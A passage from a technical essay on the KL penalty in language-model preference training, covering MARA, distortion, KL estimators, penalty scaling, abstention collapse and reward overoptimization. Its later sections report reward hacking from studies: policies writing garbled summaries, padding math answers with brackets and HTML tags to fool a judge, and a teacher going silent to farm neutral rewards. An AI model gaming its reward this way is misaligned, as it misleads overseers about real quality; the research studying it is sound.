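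GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold τ for a good response and an anchor z, the good response that the reference finds most likely. Every response y that scores at least τ then gets the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The added term cancels the reference model's bias among good responses, so all of them are equally likely at the optimum. In the two-proof example with β = 0.1, the term would raise the rarer proof's score from 1 to 1.27, and each proof would get half the probability.

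In one of the three tasks used to test MARA, a 3-billion-parameter model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favored. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the original odds between them. The ordinary runs that dropped one answer, sometimes the more likely one, must therefore have drifted away from the optimum.

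In the second task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered creative questions, which were scored by a reward model not used in training. MARA's answers averaged 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, while two standard methods averaged 1.28 and 1.32. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the forward-KL version was clearly better.

On the third task, designing drug molecules, the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.8 rose by about 4 percent on each of two benchmarks. A broader count of structurally different groups didn't clearly improve, going from 67 to 59 on one benchmark and from 35 to 36 on the other.

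MARA brings back the problem of duplicates. It gives every good string equal probability, so an answer with three acceptable wordings gets three times the probability of an answer with one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the reward by the probability of the outcome. If each update treats the divisor as fixed, training pushes each outcome's probability toward being proportional to its reward. Otherwise the probabilities cancel, and the average ratio is the same for every policy that gives all outcomes some chance. With the divisor fixed, the KL penalty only has to keep the policy near the reference, not prevent collapse. If the outcomes are final answers, extra wordings give an answer no advantage, though someone has to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

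### Average welfare when people disagree

Reproducing the split in users' preferences isn't necessarily good for those users. Suppose 70 percent of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and none from B, the other 30 percent get the reverse, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. A policy that always answers A gives an average benefit of 0.7, while one that answers A 70 percent of the time gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. By this standard, preference collapse in favor of the majority is the better outcome.

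The standard approach can also fail by this measure. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the logit rule, with precision κ. (They write β for κ and call it a temperature, although a higher value means less noise.) They compare the best average utility achievable within the same KL divergence from the reference with the average utility of the trained policy. The *distortion* of a training method is the first divided by the second, in the worst case.

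Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons record strong preferences imperfectly. Take κ = 5, and suppose 20 percent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, although its average utility is 0.2 and every other response's is 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

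$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.5 at κ = 5. Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues that trains a policy against itself, achieves this bound whatever the reference and the allowed KL divergence.

Maximizing a fitted reward does worse. Its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to κ and at most in proportion to κ² without a KL limit, but it can grow exponentially in κ with one. For example, suppose κ = 10 and almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only B, at 1. Suppose also that C is so common in the comparison data that A and B are rarely compared with each other. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it, so the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if the policy could answer C. But if the reference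 practically never produces C and divides its probability between A and B, a KL limit of ln 2 restricts the policy to those two, and it chooses B even though A's average utility is 500 times higher.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential growth comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference, such as when C is common in one and nearly absent from the other. If the method clips rewards to a limited range, its distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to κB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to κ, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

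This is more reassuring for a team that collects comparisons of its own reference model's responses than for one that reuses comparisons of another model's text. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a difference of 0.5 nats per token makes B at least 100 for a 200-token response.

### Is the reference's spread worth keeping?

One reply to these criticisms is that the penalty is meant to preserve the reference's distribution. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as a Bayesian prior, which is supposed to influence the result when the evidence is uninformative. The perplexity of 2,344 also shows how much the reference contributes, which is mostly knowledge of which strings are sensible text. No reward model in these experiments could replace that knowledge.

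I find the reply convincing for fluency but not for opinions.

The reference model's frequencies reflect its training text, and there is no reason to expect users to want opinions, or depictions of nurses, in the same proportions. The formula can't separate how common a response was in that text from how common it should be in the output, because the reference model's single probability for each response represents both.

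Xiao and colleagues' threshold on the reference's probability and MARA's threshold on the reward are both meant to keep the first role and drop the second. MARA's is riskier with a learned reward model because it removes the penalty's bias toward likely text among the highest-scoring responses, which include any gibberish that the reward model scores too highly. A reliable check on the final answer reduces this risk.

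Developers can also correct a particular bias if they know about it. Canceling nine-to-one odds takes an extra reward of β ln 9 for the rarer kind of response, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.0022 at β = 0.001. A weaker penalty means the extra reward can be smaller, but its size must be more precise. At β = 0.001, an extra reward of 0.01 instead of 0.0022 would make the rarer kind of response about 2,400 times as common as the other.

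## How the penalty acts during training

An exact optimizer would reach the regularized optimum. Real training works from a few sampled responses at a time, and the penalty in the code often differs from the one in the objective, so the model can settle on a different policy even after a very long run.

### One update

Each update starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The trainer then computes the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), for each token. These log-ratios add up to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the whole response.

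The trainer also needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. For the expected reward it is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

so each sampled response pushes its own log-probability up in proportion to its reward. Trainers usually subtract an average reward first, which reduces noise without changing the expected direction. The result is the response's advantage. They then include the gradient of the penalty, multiplied by β, and take a small step.

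### Three estimates of the divergence

Trainers estimate the KL divergence from the sampled responses. Three estimators are common, and a blog post by the researcher John Schulman popularized them under the names k1, k2 and k3:

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad k_2=\frac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

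Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference gives each 50 percent, and training has moved the policy to 80 percent A and 20 percent B. The true reverse KL is 0.193 nats. The last two columns of the table show the penalty's average gradient with respect to A's log-odds, which should be 0.222. A positive number means the penalty pulls A's probability back toward the reference.

| | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average value | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
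|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the divergence itself, and k2 is slightly biased. But k1 is noisy, and a single sample of B gives a negative estimate even though the divergence can't be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the same problem and proposes reducing the noise by replacing part of the random sampling with an exact average. k3 is never negative, and its standard deviation in this example is 0.20, compared with 0.55 for k1. That made k3 look like the best choice, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that its variance can be infinite when the two distributions are far apart.

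### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad gradient. For an unbiased estimator k, the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The left-hand part reflects how k changes for a given response, and the right-hand part reflects changes in how often the policy produces each response. Code that subtracts βk from the reward treats k as a fixed number, so it computes only the right-hand part, while code that adds βk to the loss and differentiates it computes only the left-hand part.

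Putting k1 in the reward omits part of the KL gradient, but this is harmless because that part averages zero. If k1 is in the loss instead, the reference drops out of the derivative, leaving only noise. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, as long as the responses come from the current policy.

k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way in the example. Its value is highest for B, the answer that has already become too rare, so subtracting it from the reward makes B rarer still.

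k3 in the loss does pull toward the reference, but its gradient of 0.300 is that of the forward KL. This form is widespread because GRPO uses it, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm for preference training, normally has k1 in the reward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, simulated a choice among 100 options and found that k3 in the loss led to the forward-KL optimum instead of π*. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π* but stopped short of it, at a distance that shrank when they used more samples per update.

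Reverse and forward KL penalties can have very different optima. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, β is 0.1, and each response is treated as a single decision. If the reference model succeeds half the time, the optimal success rate is 99.995 percent under reverse KL and 95 percent under forward KL. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the optimal rates are 2.2 percent under reverse KL and 90 percent under forward KL.

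Trainers usually compute the loss token by token, which ignores how an early token in a response affects the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos show that when k3 is used in the loss this way, its gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model, describes a correction that multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when sampled. This ratio is 1 right after sampling, but its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. In the two-answer example, the missing part is −0.078, which changes the gradient from 0.300 to the correct 0.222.

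### How much the choice matters in practice

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. Using k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than using k3 did, and rewards and response lengths were steadier. They present these differences as training curves, so it is hard to say how large k2's advantage is.

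In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed at least partly at every β. k1 in the loss destabilized some runs, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable. The table shows the average relative improvement in score from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss at β = 0.05.

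| | Math tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to the unbiased gradient. However, the same β doesn't penalize equally strongly in the two forms, and smaller values of β gave higher scores in both, so part of the gain could come from a difference in penalty strength.

Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing runs at the same KL divergence from the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math at β = 0.001, the two forms earned about the same reward at any given divergence. The forms differed greatly when the policy started far from the reference. In an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

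I think the evidence is strong that using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward is a mistake. The case against using k3 in the loss is weaker for short runs that stay near the reference.

Large training systems often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated policy, which biases all four forms. Shah and colleagues tested delays of 5 to 20 updates and found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

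### Why the same β means different things

Even with a correct gradient, the penalty's effective strength depends on how the code scales the reward and adds up the divergence, as well as on the β reported in a paper.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation s, so, as Mroueh's formula implies, its β acts like βs on the unscaled reward. On a prompt with a 10 percent success rate, s is 0.3, so β = 0.01 with the division corresponds to β = 0.003 without it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the division, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the group average. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, warns that, for rewards between 0 and 1, removing the division without lowering β makes the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the reward.

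Normalization also changes how far the policy moves on each prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that, when β is large and rewards are normalized, the optimum's divergence from the starting model is about 1/(2β²) on every prompt. Without normalization, it is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate on that prompt. At a success rate of 10 percent, normalization makes the divergence about 11 times as large.

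*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that if the penalty is included in the reward before the trainer normalizes it, normalization rescales both. When every response in a group is wrong, the responses differ only in their penalties, and normalization scales those differences to a standard size, so a β of 0.001 has the same effect on that group as a β of 0.1.

The penalty's strength can also depend on response length. If the code penalizes the average log-ratio per token but doesn't divide the reward by length, the penalty on a 500-token response is 1/500 of what it would be using the total log-ratio. *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s objective averages both the reward and the penalty over the response's tokens, so averaging doesn't change their relative weight within a response.

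The value of k3 also depends on whether the code applies the formula to tokens or to whole responses. If the policy has lowered the log-probability of each token in a 500-token response by 0.02, the tokens' k3 values add up to about 0.1, but k3 for the whole response is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 to avoid such large values, and k2 was the most reliable of the three in its test on Sudoku puzzles.

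Because the penalty is summed over tokens, it can also restrain some parts of a response more than others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, observe that reasoning contributes hundreds of terms to the penalty, while the decision to stop or try again contributes one. They conclude that the penalty restrains the reasoning far more than the decision. But that one term can be large, since raising the probability of trying again from 1 to 99 percent adds 4.5 nats, as much as 450 tokens that add 0.01 nats each.

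For example, suppose one team reports β = 0.04, divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and penalizes the total divergence. Another team leaves its rewards at 0 or 1 and penalizes the average divergence per token. All responses have 800 tokens. On a prompt with a 20 percent success rate, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the first team's penalty is equivalent to 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 per nat on the original reward scale. The second team needs β = 0.016 × 800 = 12.8 to match it.

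The match is temporary. If the success rate rises to 50 percent, the effective strength of β = 0.04 goes up to 0.02. If responses grow to 1,600 tokens, the effective strength of β = 12.8 falls to 0.008.

### When the pull toward the reference fades

The penalty can also lose its force when the policy has almost stopped choosing an action. Suppose a model either answers a question, with probability p, or abstains. Let v be the log-odds of answering and v₀ their value under the reference. Then

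$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=p(1-p)(v-v_0).$$

As p approaches zero, v moves further from v₀, but p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than the gap grows. The table shows the strength of the pull back toward answering when the reference answers 90 percent of the time.

| Policy's probability of answering | Pull from reverse KL | Pull from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.55 | 0.40 |
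| 10 percent | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 percent | 0.067 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.0011 | 0.90 |

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied this effect in models that gain a point for a correct answer, lose points for a wrong one and get zero for abstaining. The penalty that weakens is the standard one, KL(π‖π_ref). They write that "reverse KL" would not weaken, but they, like Tang and Munos, use that name for KL(π_ref‖π), which is usually called forward KL.

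The gradient of the reward contains the same factor p(1 − p), so it shrinks too. If every question had its own adjustable log-odds, training would still move toward the right balance, but slowly. But a network shares weights between questions. When it gets most questions wrong, training on those questions lowers its general tendency to answer, which can stop it from answering questions it would get right.

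Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right. The median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the penalty gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control that removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong, the median stayed at 1.000.

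A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 updates. The median then returned to 1.0, but the mean recovered only to 0.65.

The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and they restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing. They also prove that at typical values of β, refusing everything scores better on the penalized objective than the starting policy. The fading pull is therefore a better explanation for why the model took so long to start answering again than for why it stopped.

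k3 in the loss might look like a remedy, since its average gradient is that of forward KL. But when the model answers 0.01 percent of the time, almost all of that average comes from the one sample in 10,000 that contains an answer, which gets a weight of about 9,000. Until such a sample turns up there is almost no pull, and the update that follows it can be huge. The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* was meant to remove these extreme weights. It also restores the reverse-KL gradient, which fades.

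### Clipping

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy by clipping, which is easy to confuse with the penalty. Brown and colleagues give the clipped objective for an action with advantage A as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where π_old is the policy that generated the current batch and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 percent earns nothing extra. This isn't a hard limit, because updates for other actions can still carry the probability further.

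Clipping doesn't limit the total distance from the reference, because π_old changes with every batch. An action that starts at 1 percent probability can reach 1.2 percent after one batch, 1.44 percent after two and 95 percent after 25 without exceeding the per-batch limit. If the reference is the starting policy, the KL divergence is then about 4.2 nats. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, ρ is exactly 1 when it computes the gradient, so the penalty still has an effect but clipping doesn't.

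Another version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy and keeps a separate penalty toward the fixed reference policy. The "KL coefficient" in a paper on PPO may be the weight on either penalty, but only the penalty toward the reference discourages drift that builds up over the run.

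## What the penalty does when the reward is wrong

Regularization bias is a loss only if the reward is right. If the proxy reward (the score used in training) overrates some responses, a policy that scores below the maximum can be better than one that reaches it.

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but was trained on few answers like C, whose true reward is 0.

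| Policy | KL from the reference, in nats | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.03 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Optimum at β = 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 3.58 | 1.92 | 0.25 |

As β falls, probability first moves mainly from A to B, which raises the true reward, and then to C. The true reward peaks near β = 0.4 and then drops far below its starting point, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

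The turning point has an exact description. Let v(y) be the true reward. As 1/β grows, each response's probability changes at the rate π*(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average proxy reward under π*, so

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(v,r).$$

Weakening the penalty helps as long as the true and proxy rewards are positively correlated among the responses the policy currently gives. A high correlation among the reference model's responses doesn't guarantee this, because the policy's responses change as the penalty weakens.

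### Early experiments with learned rewards

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an early version of their reward model at a range of values of β, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers liked them less than predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimized policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote garbled summaries full of swearing.

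Mapping the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

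They wrote the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, returning to their starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher gold scores.

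When Gao and colleagues varied β, they found that, at a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. They therefore left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warned that the finding might be sensitive to training settings.

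If it held generally, the penalty would still be useful for deciding where to stop training. But given a reliable measure of quality, the penalty would have no advantage over saving checkpoints and picking the best one.

### Newer sweeps of β

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with open models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO and a proxy reward model trained on 116,000 comparisons. They tried six values of β (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and selected 0.01.

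Even at that value, over-optimization was severe. The gold model scored the policy's summaries above human-written ones 15.7 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, 55.8 percent at the best point during training, and 21.0 percent at the end. The gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, roughly 2 nats per token for summaries of at most 53 tokens. As the policy moved further from the reference, how often the proxy and gold models ranked pairs of responses the same way fell toward 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. A larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but limited how much it could improve.

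However, their sweep included no values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, trained a model of the same family and size on the same task with the same gold model. They searched six values from 0.03 to 0.08, and the best run reached a win rate of 62.2 percent. They also used more than twice as many comparisons and a different learning rate, so β can't explain the whole difference. But the 21.0 percent in the other study probably understates what a well-tuned penalty can do.

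### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues wanted to replace the KL penalty with one that discourages a particular kind of error in the proxy reward. If the true quality of a response changes only gradually between similar responses, then a jump in the proxy reward after a small formatting change must be at least partly a mistake. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights. This steers training away from such jumps and toward policies whose expected reward barely changes when the weights change slightly.

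The trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the move, approximates the gradient of the new penalty. In one experiment, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

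The main test used general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so its preferences served as the true reward. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. The researchers stopped every reinforcement learning run early, based on the run's win rate on training prompts.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
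|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every model size. The researchers repeated the whole pipeline twice more at 1.5 billion parameters, and gradient regularization won each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The larger gap at 3 billion parameters comes from a single run of each method, and the researchers tried only two values when searching for the best β at that size.

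The table also bears on the finding by Gao and colleagues. The runs without regularization also used early stopping, yet the runs with a KL penalty beat them by 4 to 9 points. If the penalty worked only by stopping the policy sooner, it shouldn't have added that much. However, the researchers tuned β for the KL runs and had nothing comparable to tune in the unregularized runs, so some of the difference may be luck in selection.

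In another test, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that scored answers to grade-school math problems on a scale of 1 to 5. It had access to the correct answers, but the policies still learned to exploit it. One 0.5-billion-parameter policy raised its scores by adding excess brackets and new HTML tags. The table gives the policies' true accuracy on test problems.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion |
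|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy failed almost completely without the KL penalty but improved greatly with it. The researchers reused β = 0.05 from their other experiments without tuning it, so a better value might narrow the gap with gradient regularization. The KL penalty brought no gain at either policy size when a rule-based check of the answer replaced the judge.

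Gradient regularization does not guard against reward-model errors that are broad and smooth, such as giving every long answer a bit too much credit, because they create no sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favor such errors. Their proof also assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, so the case for using the method on text rests on the experiments.

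### Resets against a falling β

The same study tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy. In theory this is just a way to weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the exact optimum is

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum of a single run at β/k. But on the summarization task, resets beat a tuned, fixed penalty for three of the four models.

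| Win rate | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| With reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched resetting the reference. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on, which should give the same optimum as resetting in every round. This did better than a fixed β but fell short of resetting. They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06, which should agree after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

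If two procedures have the same optimum but end with different true rewards, at least one of them hasn't reached that optimum. Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds let the policy settle in flat regions, where the reward model is more accurate. In one run they tracked closely, the gradient, the sensitivity to changes in the weights, and the reward model's error all fell together late in each round. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

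Another possible reason is the form of the penalty. Their code puts it in the loss, where GRPO normally uses k3, and k3 in the loss moves the policy toward the optimum for forward KL. Under forward KL, k rounds at β are not equivalent to one round at β/k. With two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, one round at 0.06 leaves the worse response with a probability of 2.9 percent, while five rounds at 0.3 leave it with 0.04 percent. A comparison using k1 in the reward would help separate the two explanations.

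### Heavy-tailed errors

The best theoretical argument for the KL penalty is a bound on how far the reward model's errors can grow. Let h(y) be the size of the error in the reward for y. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality that holds for every λ > 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

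The last term depends only on the reference, so only the divergence changes during training. If h is roughly normal under the reference, with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ limits the increase in average error to σ√(2·KL), which is 4σ at 8 nats and 14σ at 100 nats, where the summarizer's gold score peaked.

The bound is useful only if the last term is finite for some λ > 0. If it is infinite for every λ > 0, the reward's errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can then fail, because some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with essentially no gain in true reward.

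Suppose the chance that a response from the reference is overrated by more than t is t⁻³, for t of at least 1. About one response in 10¹⁸ is then overrated by more than a million. A new policy behaves like the reference 99.9 percent of the time and gives one of those overrated responses the other 0.1 percent. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1,500, but its KL divergence is only 0.03 nats, and its true reward hardly changes as long as the overrated responses aren't disastrous. Raising t increases the gain, which eventually exceeds the penalty however large β is. The normalizing sum Z in the exact solution is infinite, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

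If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same maneuver barely raises the proxy reward. The most overrated response in 10¹⁸ is overrated by about 9, so giving such responses 0.1 percent of the probability raises the proxy reward by only about 0.009.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the optimum's true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. Suppose the error and the true reward are both normal with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. At the optimum, each has risen by 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β². The proxy reward, which is their sum, has therefore gained twice the square root of the divergence, consistent with the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues mention. Half of that gain is in the true reward, which keeps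 rising as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues then examined open reward models, using random sampling and a search for token sequences with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails but don't prove them, because a search can miss rare failures. They also cover only the models tested. Rewards confined to a fixed range can't have heavy tails.

Yet the true reward did start to fall in the experiments of Stiennon, Gao, Ono and their colleagues. Heavy tails could explain this, but so can a more ordinary failure, in which the errors depend on quality. If the most overrated responses are also bad ones, as C was in the opening example, even light-tailed errors are enough to make the true reward fall.

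### A teacher that stops talking

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee familiar behavior either. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the reference. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply.

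The researchers used a hard limit on the divergence because they had trouble tuning a penalty. A weak penalty stopped having any effect once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented the policy from learning. They built a network whose KL divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. For a 256-token transcript, that is 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

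With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher ended up saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because silent turns are short, many fit into one conversation, and their rewards add up. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not ensure silence every time, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to make silence more likely.

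GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time.

The first few empty turns use up most of the KL allowance because they are unlikely under the reference model. After that, the reference model predicts more silence, since it has learned that text tends to continue as it began, so each further empty turn adds almost no KL. Longer conversations therefore didn't reduce the share of empty turns, which at 20 nats rose with length.

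A KL limit of K nats lets a policy put all its probability on any set of responses whose probability under the reference is at least e^(−K), which is about one in 22,000 at 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the language model but more than 10 nats from the human writing the model was trained to predict.

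Suppose people never take some action, but a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 0.1 percent because it can't rule the action out. The people's KL divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

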